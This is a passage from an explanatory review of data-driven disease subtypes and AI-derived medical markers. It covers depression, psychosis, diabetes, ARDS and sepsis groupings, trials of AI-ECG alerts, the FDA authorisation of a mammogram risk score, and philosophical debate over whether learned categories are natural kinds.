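Unlike Drysdale's patients, 250 people in this study had been randomly assigned to treatments. Patients with overactive cognitive control circuits did better than other patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine (64% responded), and those with weak attention-circuit connections did worse in a behavioural therapy (26%). With six biotypes and five treatments, there were up to 30 such comparisons, of which one or two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Each one also compares biotypes on the same treatment,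 but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which of two treatments works better for one biotype.

Attempts to treat patients by biotype are at an early stage. *A Cognitive Biotype of Depression* describes a group with poor cognitive control that makes up about a quarter of depressed patients and does worse on standard antidepressants. In *A Stratified Precision Medicine Trial Targeting Selective Mechanisms of Alpha 2A Agonism*, 17 such patients completed treatment with guanfacine, a drug meant to act on the brain circuit involved in cognitive control, and 76.5% responded. The trial had no placebo group, and depression often improves on placebo.

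*A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder* (Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), a small randomised trial, used individual predictors instead of clusters. It used brain connections, task performance and clinical information to predict who would respond to each of the two antidepressants. Among the 47 patients, the response rate was 61.5% for those given a drug that matched their prediction and 66.7% for those given one that did not.

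The differences in brain structure linked to depression may be too small to support sharp groups. *Decomposing neuroanatomical heterogeneity in depression* (Sempach, Ulrich and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which structural differences accounted for less than 2% of the variance between depressed and healthy people. Its own analysis of 5,146 people found that the thickness of the brain's outer layer varied about 6% more among depressed people than among healthy people in some regions. This is consistent with subgroups, but the extra variation was greatest in people taking antidepressants, so treatment may explain some of it.

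Researchers still use the method behind the 2016 biotypes. *Machine learning framework for depression subtype grouping*, published in 2026, clustered patients on canonical scores with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95. The Dutch study showed that correlations this high are weak evidence until researchers have tested them on other patients.

### Psychosis biotypes

A North American consortium called B-SNIP has been looking for biotypes of psychosis since 2007. Its members study people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, and schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of both. According to *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes*, they found no obvious match between biological measures and the three diagnoses.

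In *Identification of Distinct Psychosis Biotypes Using Brain-Based Biomarkers*, the consortium clustered 711 patients into three groups, called biotypes, using cognitive tests, eye-movement tasks and recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). *Markers of Schizophrenia* describes biotype 1 as having poor cognition and weak brain responses, biotype 2 as having moderately poor cognition and overactive responses, and biotype 3 as close to normal. Every diagnosis made up at least 20% of every biotype. Schizophrenia was the most common diagnosis in biotype 1 (59%), and bipolar disorder was the most common in biotype 3 (44%).

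The table shows how far each group differed from healthy people, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Bipolar | Schizo­affective | Schizo­phrenia | Biotype 1 | Biotype 2 | Biotype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test score | −1.01 | −1.51 | −1.83 | −2.58 | −1.94 | −0.35 |
| Eye-movement errors | 1.36 | 1.66 | 2.45 | 3.32 | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Background EEG activity | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.55 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
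| Brain structure | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Brain structure of relatives | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The biotypes differ from one another far more than the diagnoses do in the first three rows, but the consortium used those measures to form the biotypes, so the algorithm was bound to find groups that differ on them. Brain structure was not used in the clustering, so it makes a fairer comparison. The most and least affected biotypes are 0.40 apart on brain structure, almost the same as the 0.35 between the most and least affected diagnoses.

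A later B-SNIP study, *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure*, had a similar result. It used models to distinguish each group of patients from healthy people by their brain scans. Accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.56 for the three biotypes, and 0.64, 0.64 and 0.59 for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder. Only the model for biotype 1 could also distinguish its group from other patients. *Volume and Tempo* (2026), also from B-SNIP, reports that the biotypes have replicated in a second group of patients and that they do better than the diagnoses on several other outside measures. The biotypes' advantage over the diagnoses therefore seems to depend on the measure.

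The consortium is now testing whether the biotypes matter for treatment. Decentrialz, a website that lists clinical trials, describes a double-blind trial of clozapine for people in biotype 1, with 524 planned participants at five sites. Syfrah, a similar website, lists April 2027 as the expected completion date.

### Types or dimensions

*The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum* notes that B-SNIP also reports a continuum of severity, running roughly from bipolar disorder to schizophrenia. A single continuum can't explain everything in the table, because cognition improves steadily from biotype 1 to biotype 3, while background EEG activity is low in biotype 1, high in biotype 2 and normal in biotype 3. Patients must therefore differ on at least two quantities, but they could differ continuously on both, so the results don't require three types.

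The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), a research programme, groups symptoms that tend to occur together into broad dimensions and scores each person on all of them. The review *Schizophrenia* explains that HiTOP describes schizophrenia as high scores on two dimensions, thought disorder and detachment from other people. People just below a diagnostic threshold also get scores, instead of being counted as healthy.

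HiTOP starts from symptoms, while the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health, starts from functions such as responding to threat or reward. Researchers using RDoC are meant to study each function through genes, brain circuits and behaviour. According to *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry*, one reason to set diagnoses aside is that judging new measures by DSM diagnoses is circular. *Glyph* had the same problem with ICD codes.

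Dimensions linked to brain scans can also pass the tests that the depression biotypes failed. *Linked dimensions of psychopathology and connectivity in functional brain networks* used a version of canonical correlation analysis with safeguards against overfitting. The researchers found four dimensions, then repeated the analysis in 336 people they had set aside. The symptom weights in the two samples correlated at 0.85 for psychosis, 0.73 for disruptive behaviour, 0.59 for fear and 0.23 for mood, the dimension closest to depression. Three of the four dimensions were statistically significant in the second sample.

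Doctors can make yes-or-no decisions from a continuous measure by choosing a cut-off, as they do for high blood pressure. They can move the cut-off when new trials show who benefits from treatment, which is an advantage over sorting patients into supposed types.

### Five kinds of diabetes

Clusters of diabetes patients have replicated much better than clusters of depressed patients. In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues used k-means to cluster 8,980 adults newly diagnosed with diabetes in southern Sweden. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* lists the six variables they used: age at diagnosis, BMI, HbA1c, an antibody against the pancreas, and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance.

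One cluster consisted of people with the antibody, whose immune system attacks the cells that make insulin. *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* notes that this cluster contains type 1 diabetes and its slower adult form, both already known. The other four clusters divided type 2 diabetes into severe insulin deficiency, severe insulin resistance, mild diabetes related to obesity and mild diabetes related to age.

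*Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review, counted 22 studies that found the same four groups and 12 that confirmed the groups' links with outcomes such as eye or kidney disease. But the share of patients in each group can differ greatly between populations. In *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, a study of 541 Ghanaians, 73% of patients fell into the obesity-related group. In Sweden, the largest group was the age-related one, with 39%.

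The main challenge came from Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*. They recreated the five clusters among 4,351 patients from ADOPT, a trial that had compared diabetes drugs. The clusters did differ in how the disease progressed and which drugs worked. The team then asked whether ordinary measurements could predict the same things, and *Type 2 Diabetes* summarises the answers:

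- Age at diagnosis alone predicted the rise in blood sugar about as well as the clusters did.
- A standard measure of kidney function at the start predicted kidney disease better.
- A simple model with sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c was better at predicting the response to drugs.

The kidney comparison puts the clusters at a slight disadvantage because kidney function was not among the six variables used to form them. The drug comparison is more informative, since three of the model's four measurements were also used in the clustering. Groups do worse because splitting patients by a measurement discards some of its information. If the measurement follows a bell curve and the outcome depends on it in a straight line, splitting patients at the average keeps only 64% of the variance that the measurement could explain.

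Later comparisons had similar results. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (2026) describes an analysis of another trial, whose patients had had diabetes for almost nine years on average. The clusters predicted cardiovascular disease with a C-index of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for a crude three-level version of the SCORE calculator. They predicted kidney disease with a C-index of 0.54, compared with 0.62 for a standard kidney classification. All these values are close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so neither approach predicts well in patients with long-standing diabetes.

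### Old trials of sepsis and ARDS

Intensive care is a better setting for testing whether groups matter for treatment, because researchers can find the groups in data from old randomised trials. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a sudden failure of the lungs, usually after an infection or injury. According to *Current Insights into Clinical, Molecular, and Therapeutic Approaches*, Carolyn Calfee and colleagues (2014) applied latent class analysis to patients from two ARDS trials and found two groups. The hyperinflammatory group had higher levels of inflammatory proteins in the blood and more need for drugs to raise blood pressure than the hypoinflammatory group.

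*Cardiovascular Subphenotypes in ARDS* reports that the same two groups have since appeared in more than 3,000 patients from five trials. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) puts the 90-day death rate at 45 to 50% in the hyperinflammatory group and about 20% in the other.

The trials had compared two levels of PEEP, the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths, and two approaches to fluids. *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS* gives the death rates for PEEP, and *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* gives the death rates for fluids.

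| Treatment | Deaths, hypoinflammatory | Deaths, hyperinflammatory |
|---|---|---|
| Lower PEEP | 16% | 51% |
| Higher PEEP | 24% | 40% |
| Restricted fluids | 26% | 40% |
| Generous fluids | 18% | 50% |

In both trials, the treatment that looked better for one group looked worse for the other. This could explain why trials of all ARDS patients find no benefit. If 30% of patients are hyperinflammatory, then for every hundred patients overall, higher PEEP would prevent 3.3 deaths in that group and cause 5.6 in the other, a net increase of about two deaths.

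Patients within each group received their treatments at random, so sicker patients were not more likely to get one of them. This makes the evidence stronger than the comparison of depression biotypes after brain stimulation. But the difference in the effect of PEEP between groups was barely significant (*P* = 0.049), and researchers chose to look for it after the trial had ended. The drug results are also inconsistent. Simvastatin improved survival in the hyperinflammatory group, while rosuvastatin, a closely related drug, had no effect there.

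The PEEP review reports the fluid figures with the two treatments swapped, so a doctor who relied on those figures would choose the apparently worse treatment for both groups. The table follows the original analysis, by Katie Famous and colleagues (2017).

Researchers agree less about the patient groups in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2019 Christopher Seymour and colleagues used 29 routine measurements to find four types, which they named α, β, γ and δ. *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning* gives the total number of patients as 63,858. The 28-day death rates were 5%, 13%, 24% and 40%, according to *The Omics Complexity in Sepsis*. The types also differ in which organs fail, but the death rates are so far apart that severity probably explains much of the division.

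Other researchers have found four groups made up of different kinds of patients. *Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes in Critically Ill Patients* describes a 2015 study of 2,533 patients in which one group had liver disease and another had shock with low oxygen and confusion. Researchers continue to propose new groupings. In *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients*, Zha, Cui and colleagues (2026) clustered patients on 25 measurements.

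*Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* re-analysed 543 patients from ProCESS, a trial of a strict early treatment protocol for septic shock, and found two groups. In the smaller group, 58% of patients died under the protocol and 23% under usual care. This gap is large, but the group had only 66 people and the test for a difference between groups was borderline (*P* = 0.05).

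Doctors can assign Seymour's types quickly enough to use them. An abstract in *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2020) reports that a team did so for 549 patients within six hours of arrival at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. The study did not test treatments. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis* describes plans to check in a trial whether a set of treatments within the first hour helps γ and δ patients more. For ARDS, *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* still called the PEEP findings "hypothesis-generating" in March 2026 and asked for prospective confirmation. Patients may also change groups during treatment. *Bedside ventilatory settings guided by respiratory mechanics in acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports that many did so within four days in a different scheme with three classes of ARDS.

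### Why some groupings lasted

*Machine learning derivation of four computable 24-h pediatric sepsis phenotypes* cites five requirements for a useful group. It should be clinically relevant, biologically plausible, reproducible, responsive to treatment and "nonsynonymous", meaning that it is not just another name for a known group.

Studies meet the requirement of reproducibility most often, but it is a weak guide to which groupings last. Even arbitrary cuts through a bell curve are reproducible. The four type 2 diabetes clusters have replicated in 22 studies, yet they don't give doctors better predictions than ordinary measurements do. A failure to replicate is more informative, and the changing number of depression biotypes is a good reason not to use any of them yet.

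The most durable groups are based on a feature that most patients clearly have or clearly lack. A breast tumour usually has either many extra copies of the HER2 gene or few to none, and most people with diabetes clearly test positive or negative for the antibodies that mark autoimmune diabetes. Because few patients fall in between, different algorithms and hospitals assign patients to the same groups, and a single laboratory test can replace the clustering.

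A category can still last without a clear gap between groups. Eosinophil counts in asthma vary continuously, and people chose the cut-off for mepolizumab, but the category lasted because trials showed that the drug helps patients above it. The ARDS groups could also last, even if they are two ends of a continuum, provided that new trials confirm the differences in treatment effect.

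## Trials and prospective studies of learned markers

A marker can predict a disease accurately and still be useless if the treatment it prompts doesn't help the people it identifies. An example from cardiology, which involved no AI, concerns strokes with no obvious cause. Doctors suspect that many of these come from clots formed in the atria, the heart's upper chambers. Certain signs of atrial disease, such as a change in the P wave of the ECG or a high blood level of the protein NT-proBNP, are associated with stroke even in people without atrial fibrillation. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, so they seemed likely to help people with these signs too.

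The ARCADIA trial tested the idea in 1,015 patients who had had an unexplained stroke and had at least one of the signs. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Atrial Cardiopathy and Antithrombotic Drugs in Prevention After Cryptogenic Stroke* (2024), researchers randomly assigned half of them to the anticoagulant apixaban and half to aspirin. Both groups had further strokes at a rate of 4.4% a year. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.64 to 1.55, so a moderate benefit from apixaban is still possible. The signs did predict fibrillation, which doctors later diagnosed in 15% of the patients.

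Even an effective treatment can do more harm than good in people at high risk. Suppose a model flags people with a 10% risk of stroke, and a drug prevents a quarter of strokes but causes serious bleeding in 3% of those who take it. Treating 100 flagged people would prevent 2.5 strokes and cause 3 serious bleeds. A better AUC would not reveal this, because it doesn't measure the drug's effects.

### Three ways to randomise

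In an *access trial*, researchers randomly decide which doctors see the model's predictions, or which patients' predictions are shown. The software also scores the control patients but hides the result, which allows a fair comparison of flagged patients in the two groups. These trials have to be large. If the software flags 6% of patients and the alerts prevent five bad outcomes per hundred flagged patients, the overall rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

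A successful access trial shows that the alerts, together with whatever doctors do in response, help patients. It shows little about the learned category, because an alert based on age and pulse might have worked just as well. To test whether the category adds anything, researchers would need a third group whose doctors received alerts from an ordinary risk score.

In a *treatment trial*, such as ARCADIA, researchers randomly assign a treatment among flagged patients only. This requires a specific treatment and real doubt about whether it works. A positive result shows that the treatment helps patients in the category, but it might help other patients just as much.

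An *interaction trial* randomises the treatment among flagged and unflagged patients and compares its effect in the two groups. If a drug lowers deaths from 20% to 15% in flagged patients and does nothing for the others, the category identifies whom to treat. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence that a category matters for treatment, and the most expensive to obtain. With *N* patients and an outcome variance of σ², the estimated effect of a treatment has a variance of 4σ²/*N*. If half the patients are flagged, the estimate in each group has a variance of 8σ²/*N*, and the difference between the two estimates has a variance of 16σ²/*N*. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients.

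The result also depends on whether the benefit is measured as an absolute or a proportional reduction in deaths. A drug that prevents a quarter of all deaths will lower mortality from 20% to 15% in high-risk patients and from 4% to 3% in the rest. The absolute benefit is five times as large in the high-risk group only because those patients were sicker. A difference in the *proportion* of deaths prevented would be better evidence that the groups have different diseases. The sepsis and ARDS re-analyses compared treatment effects between groups in this way, though only after the trials had ended. None of the ECG trials described below was an interaction trial.

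### Atrial fibrillation in a normal trace

Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG may record a normal rhythm. In *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients* (2019), Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to tell from a normal trace whether the patient had fibrillation at other times. They used 649,931 normal traces from 180,922 patients, and counted a patient as positive if any of their ECGs had shown fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

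In 36,280 held-out patients, the network achieved an AUC of 0.87 using a single trace from each. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 79% of the patients with recorded fibrillation and about 20% of the others. Because only 8.4% of all the patients had recorded fibrillation, they made up roughly one in four of those flagged. Some of the other flagged patients may have had episodes that nobody recorded. Attia and colleagues suggest that the network detects scarring, thickened muscle or enlargement of the atria, which can precede fibrillation.

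However, the 2019 study used traces from 31 days before the first recorded episode onwards, and more than half of the positive test patients had their normal trace within a week of that episode, so the study did not test prediction far in advance. A trace made after the diagnosis may also show the effects of treatment, and the same group had already trained networks to detect levels of heart-rhythm drugs from an ECG. Attia and colleagues compared their AUC with those of screening tests for other diseases, but a comparison with age and sex in the same patients would have been more useful.

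Noseworthy and colleagues then tested the network on people with no known fibrillation, in *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022). The 1,003 participants had risk factors for stroke and wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The monitors detected fibrillation in 7.6% of the 633 patients the network had classed as high risk and 1.6% of the 370 it had classed as low risk. Treatment for known fibrillation cannot explain this difference, but age could explain part of it.

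Because the study was not randomised, the team estimated the effect of screening by matching participants to similar people who had not enrolled. Over about ten months, doctors diagnosed fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk participants and 3.6% of their matches. In the low-risk group, the figures were 2.4% and 0.9%. The diagnosis rate was almost three times as high among participants as among their matches in both groups, so the increase probably came from wearing a monitor, while the network identified the people in whom monitors would find the most cases. People who agree to wear a monitor for a month may also differ from those who don't.

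A Japanese study, *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, used a similar algorithm on 362 people attending health checks and found 11 new cases. The odds of fibrillation were about nine times as high outside the low-risk group as within it. Excluding people whose traces the algorithm could not classify reduced the odds ratio to 4.89, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 27.1.

Noseworthy acknowledged in Medical Xpress' *AI-guided screening uses electrocardiogram data* (2022) that whether finding these cases prevents strokes is a separate question. Two large trials of screening without AI, STROKESTOP and LOOP, had conflicting results, according to *What is next for screening for undiagnosed atrial fibrillation?*. In a British trial, researchers mailed ECG patches to half of 5,040 older people. This only modestly increased long-term diagnoses and anticoagulant use, according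 to the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025).

How long patients spend in atrial fibrillation may be a poor guide to who needs treatment. Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI-driven analysis finds no link between AF burden and stroke risk* (2026) reports that, among patients whose pacemakers had detected fibrillation, those who spent more time in it did not have more strokes.

Attia and colleagues had also proposed using the network to decide who should take anticoagulants after an unexplained stroke. Testing that proposal would need a treatment trial like ARCADIA. FindATrial's *AI analysis of ECGs to predict atrial fibrillation risk in ESUS patients* lists a study that plans to follow 92 patients with unexplained strokes using implanted monitors. It will test whether a different AI score predicts fibrillation, but it does not randomise treatment.

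### Alerts about a weak heart

The Mayo group's other main network detects a low ejection fraction, which often causes no symptoms for years. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) gives its AUC as 0.93. Researchers have tested access to alerts of this kind in two large trials.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the results of the EAGLE trial, which randomised 120 primary care teams whose 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a second trial, which used a different network at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. In that trial, Tsai, Lin and colleagues randomised 13,631 inpatients,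 none of them under a cardiologist's care, by a digit of the medical record number. Both trials counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less, within 90 days in EAGLE and within 30 days in the Taiwanese trial.

| Share of patients | EAGLE, usual care | EAGLE, alerts | Taiwan, usual care | Taiwan, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
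| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Heart scan, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Heart scan, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |

In EAGLE, the alerts led to about 11.5 more heart scans and five more diagnoses per hundred flagged patients. If the diagnoses came from the scans, 43% of the extra scans found a weak heart, compared with 38% of the scans that doctors ordered without alerts. The network therefore identified patients whom doctors had been missing and who were at least as likely to have the condition as those doctors had chosen. Repeated emails may also have contributed. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that doctors received an email suggesting a scan, then further emails if they neither ordered one nor said why not.

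The Taiwanese doctors found more cases without doing more scans. Among flagged patients who were scanned, the scan showed a low ejection fraction in 34.2% of the alert group and 20.2% of the control group. Tsai and colleagues think cardiologists helped choose whom to scan, since doctors consulted them for 29.3% of flagged patients with alerts and 23.5% of those without. They noticed this difference in consultations only after looking at the data. Most of the extra diagnoses were of ejection fractions between 31 and 40%, well below the borderline, so they probably didn't result from staff reading borderline scans as abnormal because they knew about an alert.

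Neither trial showed that patients lived longer or felt better. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the control group died within 30 days, but drugs for a weak heart were very unlikely to affect deaths that soon. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither trial was designed to measure such benefits.

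A smaller trial, *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024), looked for weak hearts in women during and after pregnancy. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, AI screening found the condition in 4.1% of women, compared with 2.0% under usual care.

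### Alerts about the risk of death

A third access trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), measured deaths. It included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors in Taiwan. A network used ECGs to estimate patients' risk of dying, and its software warned doctors when a patient's score was higher than that of 95% of an earlier reference population.

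Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among flagged patients, the death rate was 31% lower with alerts. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, notes that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main goal.

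The result needs repeating because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. One secondary finding also looks implausibly large. Among flagged patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group, a 93% reduction. The software flagged roughly a tenth of patients, so there were only about two such deaths in the alert group and about 19 in the control group. Several of the researchers may also profit from sales of the software.

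The trial provides little evidence of a new category. The network's score rose with age, heart rate and an early-warning score that hospitals already calculate from signs such as pulse and breathing. In the control group, flagged patients were also more likely to die of cancer and sepsis. The network may therefore mostly identify people who are very ill. Lin and colleagues found that flagged patients received more intensive care when doctors saw the alerts, but say they do not fully understand how the alerts reduced deaths. Alerts based on the existing early-warning score might have had the same effect, but the trial had no group that received them.

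The design also makes the measured benefit uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the researchers randomised individual patients. The same doctor could therefore treat patients with and without alerts. Doctors may have learned from the alerts to spot similar patients in the control group, which would shrink the measured benefit. They may also have given flagged patients attention that control patients would otherwise have received, which would exaggerate the benefit.

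### Flags that a test can confirm

A heart scan can show within days whether a flagged patient has a low ejection fraction. A false alarm leads to one extra scan, and a hospital that records the results will notice if the alerts become less accurate. Some false alarms may be early warnings. Siontis and colleagues report that people whom the network flagged despite a normal scan were four times as likely to develop a weak heart over the next few years as people it had not flagged.

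Fibrillation is harder to check. If a monitor records an episode, the flag was right, but a month without one doesn't prove the flag wrong, because the next episode might come later.

No test today can confirm that someone will die within 90 days or develop cancer within five years. Doctors can only compare predicted and actual rates in large groups, and acting on the prediction changes the actual rate. Suppose the software correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of death, and better care prompted by its alerts lowers the risk to 14%. Judged by the hospital's records, the software will then appear to overestimate risk. If engineers lower its estimates to match, fewer patients will reach the threshold for an alert, and some patients whom an alert would have saved will not get one.

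This affects new categories more than established ones. Low ejection fraction was already a recognised condition with a standard test, so EAGLE tested a cheaper way of finding it. A new category has no standard test, and researchers have to develop one before doctors can check individual patients. For the ECG signal that predicts sudden cardiac death, the test might be a scan or tissue sample showing the scarring that Obermeyer's team suspects.

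### How the FDA authorised a breast cancer risk score

On 30 May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Allix5, software from the company Clairity that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram alone. Such estimates can be confirmed only by following women to see who develops cancer. The FDA placed the software in class II, its middle risk category, and set conditions for this and any similar product.

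The conditions concern performance. The company must test the software on representative patients whose images it did not use in development, following a plan fixed in advance. It must report, by hospital, demographic group and type of machine, how well the software ranks patients by risk and how closely predicted risks match actual ones. It must also show that the output stays consistent when the equipment or the patient's position changes, and keep monitoring performance after the product goes on sale. The FDA asks for a technical description of the algorithm, but it does not ask which features of the breast the algorithm uses or why they precede cancer, or require a trial showing that women benefit.

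Innolitics' *DEN240047* (2025), a database entry on the device, reports an AUC of 0.70 in the main study, against a target of 0.64. The study covered 77,511 mammograms from 44,112 women, but did not show that the software works for women with breast implants. An AUC of 0.70 is modest, and part of it may reflect age, which doctors already know. Some of the cancers diagnosed within five years may have been present but unnoticed on the first mammogram, so the software could be partly detecting existing cancers instead of predicting future ones.

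The FDA therefore limited the product to certain Hologic machines and said doctors should not use it to detect cancer or as the only basis for a decision. These limits leave doctors to decide what to do for a woman with a high score. The product is now in use under the name Clairity Breast, and AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports its first clinical use at a Boston hospital.

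The new product class covers only breast images, so it excludes retinal heart-risk scores such as Reti-CVD. In May 2026 the FDA also cleared ArteraAI Breast, which uses digital images of tissue to estimate the prognosis of women who already have breast cancer.

### Whether a marker needs a known mechanism

People who think good outcomes are enough can point to aspirin, which doctors had used for more than 70 years before John Vane and colleagues showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Requiring an explanation first would have denied patients a drug that helped them. By the same reasoning, if several trials confirmed that the Taiwanese alerts save lives, hospitals would have good reason to use them even if nobody knew what the network had detected.

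A plausible mechanism also does not guarantee that a treatment will work. ARCADIA's researchers had a good account of how diseased atria could cause strokes, but the anticoagulant did no better than aspirin.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a network's input depends on the machine, its settings and the patients. A trial therefore tests a network together with the equipment and patients at the trial sites. A new scanner or a software update can change the input without anyone noticing, and the network will still produce scores that look normal. The pneumonia networks that had learned to recognise hospitals would fail in this way. Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, also object that existing ECG risk models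 offer neither an explanation nor guidance on what to do for an individual patient.

The FDA relies on monitoring to catch such failures, but monitoring is slow when the outcome takes years. Suppose a clinic scores 10,000 women a year, 2% of whom will develop breast cancer within five years. If the cancers are spread evenly, about 40 will appear in the first year. With so few cases, the AUC has a standard error of nearly 0.05, so a drop from 0.70 to 0.60 would be barely distinguishable from random variation. The clinic could notice a problem sooner if the average score jumped after a change of scanner, but a network can lose its ability to rank patients while its average score stays the same.

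Knowing the mechanism can also help researchers choose a treatment. In ARCADIA, apixaban looked somewhat better among patients chosen for the ECG sign and somewhat worse among those chosen for the blood protein, though neither result was statistically significant. In an editorial quoted by HCPLive (2024), Bruce Ovbiagele suggested that future studies use markers that reflect disease of the left atrium as directly as possible. Researchers cannot tell whether an unexplained network score meets that standard.

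Hospitals may be able to guard against silent failure without a complete biological explanation of the feature that a network uses. If researchers can name and measure the feature, a hospital can record the same patients on its old and new machines and check within days whether the feature has changed. The slurred wave in the sudden-death study allows such a check, but only for the small part of that network's signal that the wave explains.

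## Arguments over whether a learned category is real

A trial can show that treating the patients a model flags helps them, but doctors also need to know whether the model's category will hold for patients, scanners and treatments that no study has covered. Philosophers call the general form of this problem the new riddle of induction.

### Grue and the limits of past data

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed his riddle of induction with an invented colour word, "grue". Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, defines it as "green before time t or blue after time t". Suppose *t* is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements predict different colours for next year. Goodman called a category projectible if observed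 cases support claims about unobserved ones, as they do for green but not for grue.

It is hard to say why "green" is a better category than "grue", which means green before a date *t* and blue afterwards. The date in its definition is not enough reason to reject "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t* and green afterwards) would need a date to define green, as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer green only because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that the habit is no accident, since evolution favoured ancestors who noticed similarities that helped them survive. This gives us some reason to trust our judgements of similarity about the colour of fruit, but much less about heart traces, which those ancestors never had to read.

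The same riddle applies to a network. Its training data specify the answers only for the patients they include. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort ten new patients into two groups, and all of them are consistent with the data. The network's design and training determine which one it produces.

External validation rules out some of these possibilities. If a network has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner, its rule fails at other hospitals rather than at time *t*, and a test elsewhere will usually expose it. But such tests cover only current patients and medical practice. A model that predicts hospital stays from vertebrae thinned by steroids could pass everywhere until time *t*, when doctors switched to another drug.

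Most external tests also check only one inference, from an image to a label, whereas a good category supports many inferences. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts categories such as "water" and "dog" with "things to take from one's home during a fire". We can infer a great deal about something from knowing that it is a dog, but the things we would rescue from a fire may have nothing else in common.

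### Natural kinds and practical kinds

Philosophers call categories that reflect the structure of the world natural kinds. On the strictest view, every natural kind has an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes as a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for membership. Chemical elements fit this view well, since any atom with 79 protons is gold, but few diseases do.

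Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. In type 1 diabetes, thirst, weight loss, high blood sugar, low insulin and certain antibodies tend to occur together because the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. A patient can lack the antibodies and still have the disease, and the category's borders can be vague. The category is projectible because the same mechanism should produce the same properties in the next patient who has it.

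Boyd (1991) discusses an objection from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought that enthusiasts had stretched the idea of natural kinds until it covered all but the most arbitrary categories. The objection has some force in medicine, because almost any group of patients has some mechanism in common. Boyd's account therefore needs a mechanism that explains why a category's particular properties occur together.

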